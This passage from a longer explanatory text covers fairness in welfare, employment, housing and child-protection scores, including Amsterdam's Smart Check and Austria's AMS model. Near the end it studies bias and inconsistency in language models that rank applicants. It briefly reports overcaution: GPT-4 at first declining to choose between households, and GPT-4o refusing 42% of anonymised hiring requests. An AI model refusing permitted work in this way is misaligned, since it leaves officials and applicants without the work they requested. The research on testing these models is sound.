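| With the label | 50 (10%) | 30 | 350 (70%) | 250 |
| Label deleted | 150 (30%) | 110 | 350 (70%) | 250 |

Deleting the label didn't reduce the number of newcomers the office flags. The gap between the groups narrowed only because the office now flags 100 more locals, who are flagged because of the inspectors' strictness towards newcomers.

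Better records would do more. If inspectors rechecked the files by one standard, the recorded risk for people with two addresses would fall to its true level of 20%, and the office would flag only the 50 locals and 150 newcomers with three or more. Newcomers would still be three times as likely as locals to face a check, but now because they actually move more.

### Three measures that can't all be equal

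Whether this last result is fair depends partly on which measure the office uses. The selection rate is the share of a group that the office flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have made an error.

| Measure, with accurate records | Locals | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/500 = 30% |
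| False-positive rate | 30/425 = 7% | 90/385 = 23% |
| Precision | 20/50 = 40% | 60/150 = 40% |

An official who looks at precision will find nothing wrong, because a flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups. But a newcomer who filled in every form correctly will object to the false-positive rate, which is more than three times as high for newcomers as for locals.

The office can't satisfy everyone by making all three measures equal. Let *s* be a group's selection rate, *v* the precision and *b* the share of the group whose claims contain errors. People whom the office flags wrongly make up *s*(1 − *v*) of the group, and people with correct claims make up 1 − *b*, so

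false-positive rate = *s*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *b*)

If two groups have the same *s* and *v*, their false-positive rates can match only if *b* is also the same, unless the score flags no one or never flags anyone wrongly. Here *b* is 15% for locals and 23% for newcomers. If the office flagged 20% of each group with 40% precision, the false-positive rates would be 12/85 (14.1%) for locals and 12/77 (15.6%) for newcomers.

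The unavoidable gap is only 1.5 percentage points, while the actual gap is 16, so an agency can't excuse a large gap just by citing the mathematics. When the invented office corrected its records, the gap narrowed on all three measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

### When adding the label reduces the gap

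Now suppose that moving house is a weaker sign of error among newcomers, because having a short lease has little to do with how carefully someone fills in forms. Newcomers' risk of error is 10% with one or two addresses, 20% with three and 40% with four or more. The locals' risks are the same as before, and the records are accurate. Among people with at least three addresses, 100 of the 150 newcomers and 40 of the 50 locals have had exactly three.

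A score without the label that marks people as locals or newcomers gives all 140 people with three addresses the same risk. Their claims contain 36 errors, so that risk is 26%, and the office flags them all. With the label, the locals in this group get a risk of 40% and the newcomers 20%, so the office does not flag the newcomers.

| Score | Group | Selection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
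|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | Locals | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| | Newcomers | 30% | 26% | 27% |
| With the label | Locals | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| | Newcomers | 10% | 7% | 40% |

All three measures can match this time because errors are equally common in the two groups, at 15%. The office finds 40 errors instead of 60, but with half as many checks.

The drawback is that a local with three addresses is checked while a newcomer with three isn't. If the label records ethnicity, this is direct discrimination, even though it removes a disadvantage. The argument also needs good evidence that the feature means different things in the two groups. Researchers made the same kind of argument about creatinine when they put race into the kidney-function formulas, and their evidence was weak.

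### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of it through a public records request. They reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank records or turn up at an applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said in such cases the city had "wrongly harassed people". The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a problem. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

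An earlier Amsterdam tool, the Fraud Scorecard, had used education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Smart Check's designers left out gender, nationality and age, which they thought would lead to bias, and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They kept 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, also lists income and housing situation. Unlike Rotterdam's model, Smart Check was a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributed to a score.

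The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective.

### The bias in the first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged ones again, without any consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as Lighthouse Reports gives them, show how much the choice of measure matters. (Precision here is 100% minus the share of flags that were wrong.)

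| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on every measure except precision, where Dutch applicants fared worse because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

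This choice has a weakness that the city doesn't seem to address in its reasoning. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had applications that didn't warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the city would have met its target. But among people whose applications didn't warrant investigation, the model would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the Dutch ones.

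Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag them as applicants with a Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they had erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the records

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting the past cases it was trained on. Among cases worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases.

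In the invented office's biased records, 230 of 500 newcomers' files (46%) and 75 of 500 locals' files (15%) show errors. One common reweighting formula would count each newcomer's recorded error as 0.66 of a case and each newcomer's clean file as 1.29. For locals, the weights would be 2.03 and 0.82. Both groups then have the same weighted error rate, 30.5%, but reweighting can't correct what the inspectors recorded wrongly. In the weighted records, the risk for people with two addresses is 30%, down only from 33%. The office would still flag them, although their true risk is 20%.

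In Amsterdam it seemed to work. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city hadn't tried to correct any other gaps, and the gap between men and women remained. The difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as did the difference in false-positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city later said it hadn't included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

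Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that fairness between large groups could hide unfairness in smaller ones. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 migrant women, 10 of 100 migrant men, 10 of 100 local women and 20 of 100 local men. It then wrongly flags 30 of 200 women and 30 of 200 men, and the same numbers of migrants and locals. Tests by sex and by origin would both show equal rates, although migrant women are twice as likely as migrant men to face a needless check. Testing every combination is possible in principle, but the groups soon become too small to measure.

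### The claimants' council

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's criticism led the team to use fewer features and to drop age. The council still opposed the project after two more meetings, and it stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 it wrote, "Such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued." It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

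The council took this position two months before the city discovered the first model's bias, so a better test result wouldn't have resolved its objection. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. Members wanted the city to address heavy paperwork, suspicion of claimants and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because of "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but that doesn't resolve the concern about proportion. The model looked for errors as well as fraud, which somewhat weakens the argument from the 3% figure, but it would still have scored every applicant to help officials find a small minority.

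The city went ahead despite the council's opposition. It now lists Smart Check in Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, which credits the council with "valuable input" but doesn't mention that opposition. Someone reading only that page would think the consultation had succeeded. The city has since abolished the council under City of Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The proposal dates from December 2023, within weeks of Smart Check's end, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

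### The pilot and the decision to stop

The live pilot ran for about three months in 2023 (April to July according to the city's register, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The algorithm flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

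Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the number of flags. The model sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. This threshold would have been easy to raise, and it was probably too low for ordinary applicants, who gave far less cause for investigation than the people in the training data.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The city had reweighted only by nationality, but the gap between men and women also reversed, so the reweighting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, about the share in the earlier figures, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With more wrong flags, a 22% gap would be less likely to arise by chance.

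De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but De Koning accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating". In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

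In 2025 Bodaar said the city had perhaps been unwise to start with one of the most complicated systems. On using AI to assess welfare applicants again, he said "Niente, zero, nada." Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was less comfortable with stopping, because it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. In the pilot, the model had erred against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

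The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Testing for bias requires the deleted data

Amsterdam could discover these biases only because it had data on applicants' nationality and sex, which it kept out of the model. Without that data, it could have counted the wrong flags but not identified which groups received them. It also needed nationality to reweight the records. The first of eight steps in a guide to bias analysis on Open Research Amsterdam is to decide which sensitive traits to investigate, such as nationality and country of birth.

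A bias test can only compare groups that the data identifies. Someone born in Amsterdam to Moroccan parents and holding only a Dutch passport counts as Dutch by nationality and by country of birth. If the model had treated such people worse, neither the nationality test nor the country-of-birth test would have detected it. The city would have needed data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects more strictly than nationality.

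Agencies have good reason to be wary of collecting more personal data, as the Dutch benefits office's misuse of nationality data showed. If an agency stores people's ethnicity for a yearly test, a later government or a careless employee could use that data for other purposes.

The EU's AI Act allows such data for bias tests under strict conditions. The current wording is in Article 4a, which European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted in July 2026 in place of the old Article 10(5). Developers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process sensitive data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

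- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer applies up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
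- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

The old provision covered only developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to bodies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, if bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It "does not create any obligation" for this wider group to test. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias once the postponed rules take effect, and the permission already applies so that they can prepare.

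EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complains that the changes weaken or complicate the safeguards on sensitive data. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies advised in January that processing this data should remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" test but applies it to many more organisations.

In the Netherlands, an agency may have to test for discrimination anyway. According to a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the data protection authority's view is that Article 22 of the GDPR allows public bodies to select people by algorithm only if they periodically check for discrimination and deal with it.

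Two of the conditions could make testing harder. An agency that deleted its sensitive data after the first clean result would have to collect it again to notice if bias returned in a new form, as it did in Smart Check after the city thought it had corrected the problem. A ban on sharing the data also keeps out independent auditors unless they can work without seeing it. When data protection law stopped Amsterdam from handing over individual records, journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real data and returned only totals for each group. But the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

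An agency with a very simple model may not be able to rely on Article 4a. If the Act doesn't cover CNAF's score, CNAF presumably can't use this permission and would need another GDPR exception to test the score for bias by ethnic origin.

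## Scores that decide who gets help

In Amsterdam, a high score could lead to an applicant being investigated. Employment and homelessness services use similar records to score people and decide whom to help, so a feature that would otherwise count against someone can work in their favour. Whether it does depends on what the agency offers people with high, medium and low scores.

### Austria's score for job-seekers

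In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model to estimate each job-seeker's chance of finding work. The AMS planned to require advisers nationwide to use the model from January 2021.

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) defines two outcomes. The short-term outcome is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term outcome is at least 180 days within two years. Job-seekers with a short-term chance above 66% go into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group.

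The published equation estimates the short-term chance of people who have just become unemployed and have complete records. It adds up a number for each feature and turns the total, *x*, into a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The starting value of 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%, is for an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, works in services, lives in a favourable area, and has had steady work and no unemployment in the past four years.

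The table applies the main coefficients to two invented Austrians, Martin and Lena. Both are 35, have a small child, finished an apprenticeship and registered as unemployed in one of the past four years. They otherwise match the man at the starting value.

| Feature | Coefficient | Martin | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 | | −0.14 |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
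| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | | |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 | | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | | |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | | |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | | |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Total | | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Short-term chance | | 71% | 65% |

Martin's child doesn't affect his score, because the model counts care duties only for women. (The earlier unemployment raises both scores, probably because many people with such records are seasonal workers whose employers take them back.)

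Martin lands in the high group and Lena almost certainly in the middle one. The middle group was to get the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly anyway. In material for its clients, it explained that it wanted outside providers to counsel the low group more intensively, which would free advisers' time for the middle group. People in the low group could still use 90% to 95% of support measures but not expensive specialist training, PPC Land reports.

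So Lena's sex and care duties lower her score and get her more help than Martin gets. If she were 52 and had a health impairment, her short-term chance would be 35%. Placement in the low group depends on the long-term chance, which this equation doesn't give, but she would be much closer to that group, and there the same two features could keep her from getting a training place. So a negative coefficient alone isn't enough to tell whether a feature helps or harms the person who has it.

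### Describing the labour market or deciding about it

Johannes Kopf, who heads the AMS, defended the model as a description of the labour market. On this view, employers disadvantage women and older people, and a model that ignored this would be less accurate and would put some women in the high group, where they'd get less support. The published figures partly support his argument. Among newly unemployed people with complete records, 39% of men and 21% of women fell in the high range, 58% of men and 74% of women in the middle, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low range.

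Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020) object in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that a model built on past employment carries the labour market's inequalities into decisions about future support. Even if the model describes job seekers' prospects accurately, that doesn't justify the way the AMS used it to allocate support. Employers' reluctance to hire a disabled woman of 52 could be a reason to spend more on her or less, and the model's coefficients don't show which is right.

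The share of people placed in the low group also rose quickly with time unemployed. The group included 4% of those with complete records at the start, but 45% of those still looking for work after a year. Among people in Vienna with fragmented work histories, it included 29% on the first day. Predictions for the low group at the start were right 85% of the time, so about one person in seven would have met the long-term target despite being predicted to miss it.

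### The case about the advisers

The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, effective January 2021. It argued that no law authorised this kind of profiling and that advisers with little time might simply adopt the score. AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and told staff that advisers made the decisions, but its slides listed exceptions, such as when a further check of the job-seeker's prospects contradicted the adviser.

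The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, and Austria's high court overturned that judgment three years later. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the judges accepted that employment law let the AMS process the data, including health data. But under the SCHUFA ruling, it wasn't enough that an adviser made the final decision, and the lower court had not established how far advisers would rely on the score.

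On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers had to interview each job-seeker first, that they could see the reasons for a classification and correct it, and that the software couldn't overwrite their corrections. The court relied heavily on training and written rules for a nationwide system that never started, so nobody knows how often advisers would have disagreed with the score in practice.

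The ruling came too late to save the project, because the AMS had deleted everything in autumn 2020 and lost most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Kopf said the AMS would not revive the system. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The dispute was about data protection, so the ruling did not settle whether an employment service may give weight to a woman's care duties and ignore a man's.

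### Points for being vulnerable

The US federal housing department requires local homelessness services to give priority to the people with the greatest need, whereas the AMS would have favoured those in the middle. Many services used the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire about housing history, health and safety. It appeared in 2013 and had spread to at least 39 states by 2015 (Moses and Oliva, 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*).

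Single adults score from 0 to 17. The recommendation is no housing help for scores of 0 to 3, "rapid re-housing" (usually short-term help with rent) for 4 to 7, and permanent housing with support services for 8 or more.

People earn points by reporting problems such as mental illness or drug use, so hiding them lowers a person's priority. Many had learned to hide these problems because admitting them could once keep a person out of a housing programme. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) quotes a Minnesota assessor who said, "Now we're asking people to be super honest".

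Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from four areas in Oregon, Washington and Virginia. Among single adults, white people scored higher on average than people of colour and more often scored in the range for permanent housing. Recommendations for families showed no such pattern. KNKX reported that the average difference was "small" but statistically significant. A small difference can matter when one point separates short-term rent help from a permanent home.

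The gap could reflect a real difference in vulnerability, but other evidence makes the questionnaire hard to trust on this point. Race predicted the answers on 11 of its 16 subscales, and part of it came from research on mostly white, male, long-term homeless people. Scores were also very weakly linked to established measures of mental health and addiction. Moses and Oliva describe one study in which scores predicted which young people would become homeless again, and another that found the opposite for adults.

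OrgCode, which co-created the VI-SPDAT, announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It complained that some staff had no proper training and that communities were using the score alone to allocate housing, although it had designed the questionnaire as one part of an assessment. If communities return to caseworkers' discretion, a person's chance of housing may depend on which caseworker they get.

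Some areas wrote new questionnaires. The Central Valley Health Policy Institute's *Racial Equity Analysis* describes one for Fresno and Madera counties in California, designed to assess vulnerability more fairly across racial groups, sexual orientations and gender identities. Part of Oregon introduced another in 2022, and researchers at HRAC, a homelessness research centre in Portland, then evaluated it.

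Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has mostly replaced interviews with an estimate based on county records. Since 2020 its Allegheny Housing Assessment has estimated three risks over the next year: a stay in a psychiatric hospital, a jail booking and frequent visits to emergency rooms. People no longer have to describe their worst experiences to a stranger to earn points. But the model is based only on harm that leaves a public record, so it may miss a woman who avoids hospitals and sleeps in a violent partner's flat. Jail bookings also partly reflect where the police make arrests. The county uses a separate set of questions for people with too few records.

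### The same records at the child-protection hotline

The county also uses its records to score families reported for possible neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given call screeners a number from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will remove a child from the home within two years. The screener decides whether to send an investigator, but an investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

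A mother's time in jail or psychiatric care can therefore move her up the list for a flat, but it can also make an unwelcome visit from an investigator more likely, though the prediction may be sound in both cases.

Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), calculated that a quarter of the family tool's variables were direct measures of poverty, such as the use of public benefits. The county's data don't include therapy that parents pay for privately. The county replied that receiving benefits lowered some families' scores. That answers the charge that the tool always penalises families for receiving benefits, but it doesn't address the lack of data on private care.

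The county left race out of the model. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the scores alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. Screeners' actual decisions produced a gap of 9 points. County officials called the calculation hypothetical, because staff could always override the tool. An evaluation that the county commissioned from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found that racial differences in how often the county opened cases narrowed after the launch. The two findings are compatible, because screeners who use the score may produce smaller racial gaps than either the score alone or screeners without it.

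In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county replied that parents with disabilities might need additional support. That may be true, but a need for support justifies offering a service, whereas a high score from the tool leads to an investigation. The county kept using the tool after the report, and no finding from the department seems to have become public.

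Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised features that record whether someone had *ever* been in jail or received certain services. A parent can never remove such a feature. In a housing score, the same permanence is much less objectionable because it preserves a person's claim to help.

Call screeners had practical objections. Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed screeners at work and found that they had little information about which features the tool used. The score also left out the allegation. Screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted removal within the next two years.

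Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that predictive tools would make existing problems worse, and suggested using data to examine the agency or to find support for families. Allegheny County's Hello Baby program is close to the second suggestion. It uses a predictive score to offer voluntary help to parents of newborns. Parents can opt out, and the county has promised not to use the score in investigations. Parents who doubt that promise have a reason to refuse help.

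### Predicted risk and predicted benefit

The housing score and the family score both estimate who will do badly, but not how much a flat or an investigator's visit would help. Suppose a service has one supported flat and three applicants, and knows each applicant's chance of being homeless in a year.

| Applicant | Without the flat | With the flat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
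| Omar | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Pia | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Nadia gets the flat under a risk score, and Omar gets it under a benefit score. Omar would also get it under the Austrian rule, but only because his chances are moderate. The rule is based on the assumption that people with moderate chances gain most, and it doesn't involve estimating anyone's gain.

Each method makes different features relevant. Severe mental illness may raise a person's risk whatever the service offers, but its effect on the expected benefit depends on the help available. Someone who is very ill may gain a great deal from a flat with a support worker and almost nothing from three months' rent. A benefit score also needs facts about the service, such as how far away it is and whether the staff speak the applicant's language.

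Benefit is much harder to estimate, because records show how each person fared either with help or without it, never both. In the Austrian equation, people who previously attended AMS training score 0.21 lower. This may reflect who gets sent to training rather than any harm it does, because advisers tend to send people who are already struggling. The safest way to separate the two explanations is to allocate some places by lottery and compare people who got a place with those who didn't.

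Such comparisons do not consistently favour helping either the neediest people or those in the middle. Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess studied an experiment in which more than 53,000 US students could receive reminders to renew their financial aid. Reminders worked best when aimed at students with a middling chance of renewing on time, and targeting those with the lowest chance worked poorly. But David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018), who pooled more than 200 studies of employment programmes, found larger effects for women and the long-term unemployed. Long unemployment pushed Austrians into the low group, so the AMS might have withheld its most expensive training from people who would have gained from it.

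Even an accurate benefit score can be unfair to people whom existing services don't suit. A job-seeker who uses a wheelchair will gain little from a course on the third floor of a building without a lift. The score would correctly rank her low, but the employment service would do better to move the course to the ground floor.

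## Telling an AI agent which considerations it may use

Austria's equation for job-seekers used a fixed set of recorded facts, so a letter in a job-seeker's file about her church would have had no effect. Designers of such a system can exclude a feature by leaving its column out of the data, although other columns may still act as proxies for it.

An AI agent is a language model (software that reads and writes text) that can also take actions, such as searching records or sending emails. Suppose a council asks an agent to rank applicants for its flats. The agent reads the whole file, including the letter about the church. If it has a web browser, it can find an applicant's old court case. It can also infer unrecorded facts, such as a likely country of birth from a surname and the name of a school. A list of permitted columns doesn't restrict the agent to those considerations, because it can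 use information outside the table. Officials have to describe the permitted considerations in words and then check whether the agent uses only those.

### How language models have ranked people

US homelessness services are supposed to put the greatest need first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) showed eight language models ten pairs of households from St Louis and asked which household in each pair should get long-term housing with support, leaving the other with an emergency shelter. The instructions mentioned need but didn't define it. When the models saw only a forecast of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight favoured the household with the lower risk. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, but it chose when the researchers repeated the question.

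The researchers then had two small models rank 1,584 real households, in separate lists for single adults, families and young people. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs in a list, using the households' answers to the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, and a formula turned the comparisons into a ranking. The researchers did this twice. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

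The rankings also had almost no relation to the official VI-SPDAT scores. That is weak evidence against the models, since those scores are themselves hard to trust. The models' inconsistency between runs is stronger evidence. The influence of particular answers changed between runs too. For example, sleeping in a car moved single adults in opposite directions in the first and second rankings by Meta's Llama model. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences.

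An office can check for such problems before it relies on a ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend two tests. The first looks for contradictions within one run. A model that puts Nadia ahead of Omar, Omar ahead of Pia and Pia ahead of Nadia has produced a circle, which no ranking can respect. If *T* is the number of circles and *T*ₘₐₓ the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

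ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*ₘₐₓ

Five applicants form ten groups of three. At most five of these groups can be circles, so two circles give a ζ of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. In a long list, at most about a quarter of the groups can be circles, so if 5% of the groups are circles, ζ is about 0.8.

The second test is to repeat the whole ranking and count the pairs of applicants that keep their order. Five applicants make ten pairs. If eight pairs keep their order and two switch, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement, is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

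A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets, three of homelessness records and one of emergency department records. Qwen, a model from Alibaba, gave the most repeatable rankings in all four but had the most circles in three of them. More comparisons can make a ranking more repeatable without making the individual judgments better. Neither test can detect a bias that a model applies every time, so a model that ranked everyone alphabetically would pass both.

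These models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, because the researchers ran them on their own computers to protect the records. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well be steadier. But a housing office with confidential files might choose a small model for the same reason.

Larger models made more consistent kidney choices, perhaps too consistent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on choices that earlier studies had given to people, including Freedman's 28 pairs. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' drinking or health. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Freedman's participants also mostly favoured younger patients, but they usually preferred a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old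 who drank heavily and had had cancer. These models in effect used a single feature as a priority class, while people treat it like points that other features can outweigh. An instruction that age "may be considered" would permit both uses.

In cases from Boerstler's study where people disagreed, the models also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to how many hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time waited. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, the models hardly ever chose it, although people often did.

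Further training on human choices can make a model's choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-source models, only one of which was among the nine, on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler model that officials could print out and read, reached 78%. A language model may therefore add little when the facts are already in a table. Its advantage is that it can read letters and reports, but these can also introduce inadmissible facts.

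### Changing one trait at a time

A paired-profile test shows whether a trait affects a model's answer. The tester submits two copies of an application that differ in one trait, such as the applicant's apparent ethnicity, and compares the results. Economists tested employers this way long before language models existed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which otherwise identical résumés got more replies with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. The 2026 paper automates the method by having language models write neutral résumés and then add one trait at a time.

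Suppose a council tests its agent on two copies of each of 1,000 housing applications, one with an English surname and one with a Somali surname. The table shows which copies the agent shortlists.

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| Both copies shortlisted | 280 |
| Only the English surname shortlisted | 50 |
| Only the Somali surname shortlisted | 30 |
| Neither shortlisted | 640 |

The agent shortlists 33% of the applicants with English surnames and 31% of those with Somali ones, a gap of 2 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses the same subtraction to compare Black and white applicants, with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model. The result differs in 80 of the council's pairs, but the gap doesn't show most of these differences because they cancel out.

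Some of the 80 differences may have nothing to do with the surname, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The council should also test pairs of identical copies to see how often this happens. If 60 of those pairs differ, random variation accounts for most of the 80. But chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 only about one time in thirty. In that case, the council has two problems, a probable bias against Somali surnames and a larger amount of arbitrariness.

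Early results suggested that instructions could reduce the bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision. In some settings, the model favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination, reduced these differences considerably.

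Instructions worked less well in later, more realistic tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women, despite instructions that had worked in simpler tests. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including the fairly recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Japanese résumés. All five favoured women, and telling them to be neutral about gender made no meaningful difference.

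So a council can't assume that a model will repeat the usual human prejudices, or that one sentence in its instructions will remove any bias it has. Karvonen and Marks got better results by finding the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the big commercial services don't have.

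Removing names from the files is an alternative, but it can unexpectedly lead a model to refuse requests. In the Japanese study, a filter that hid personal details triggered a safety mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which then refused 42% of the requests. A housing office would need to make sure that any application the model refuses still reaches a person.

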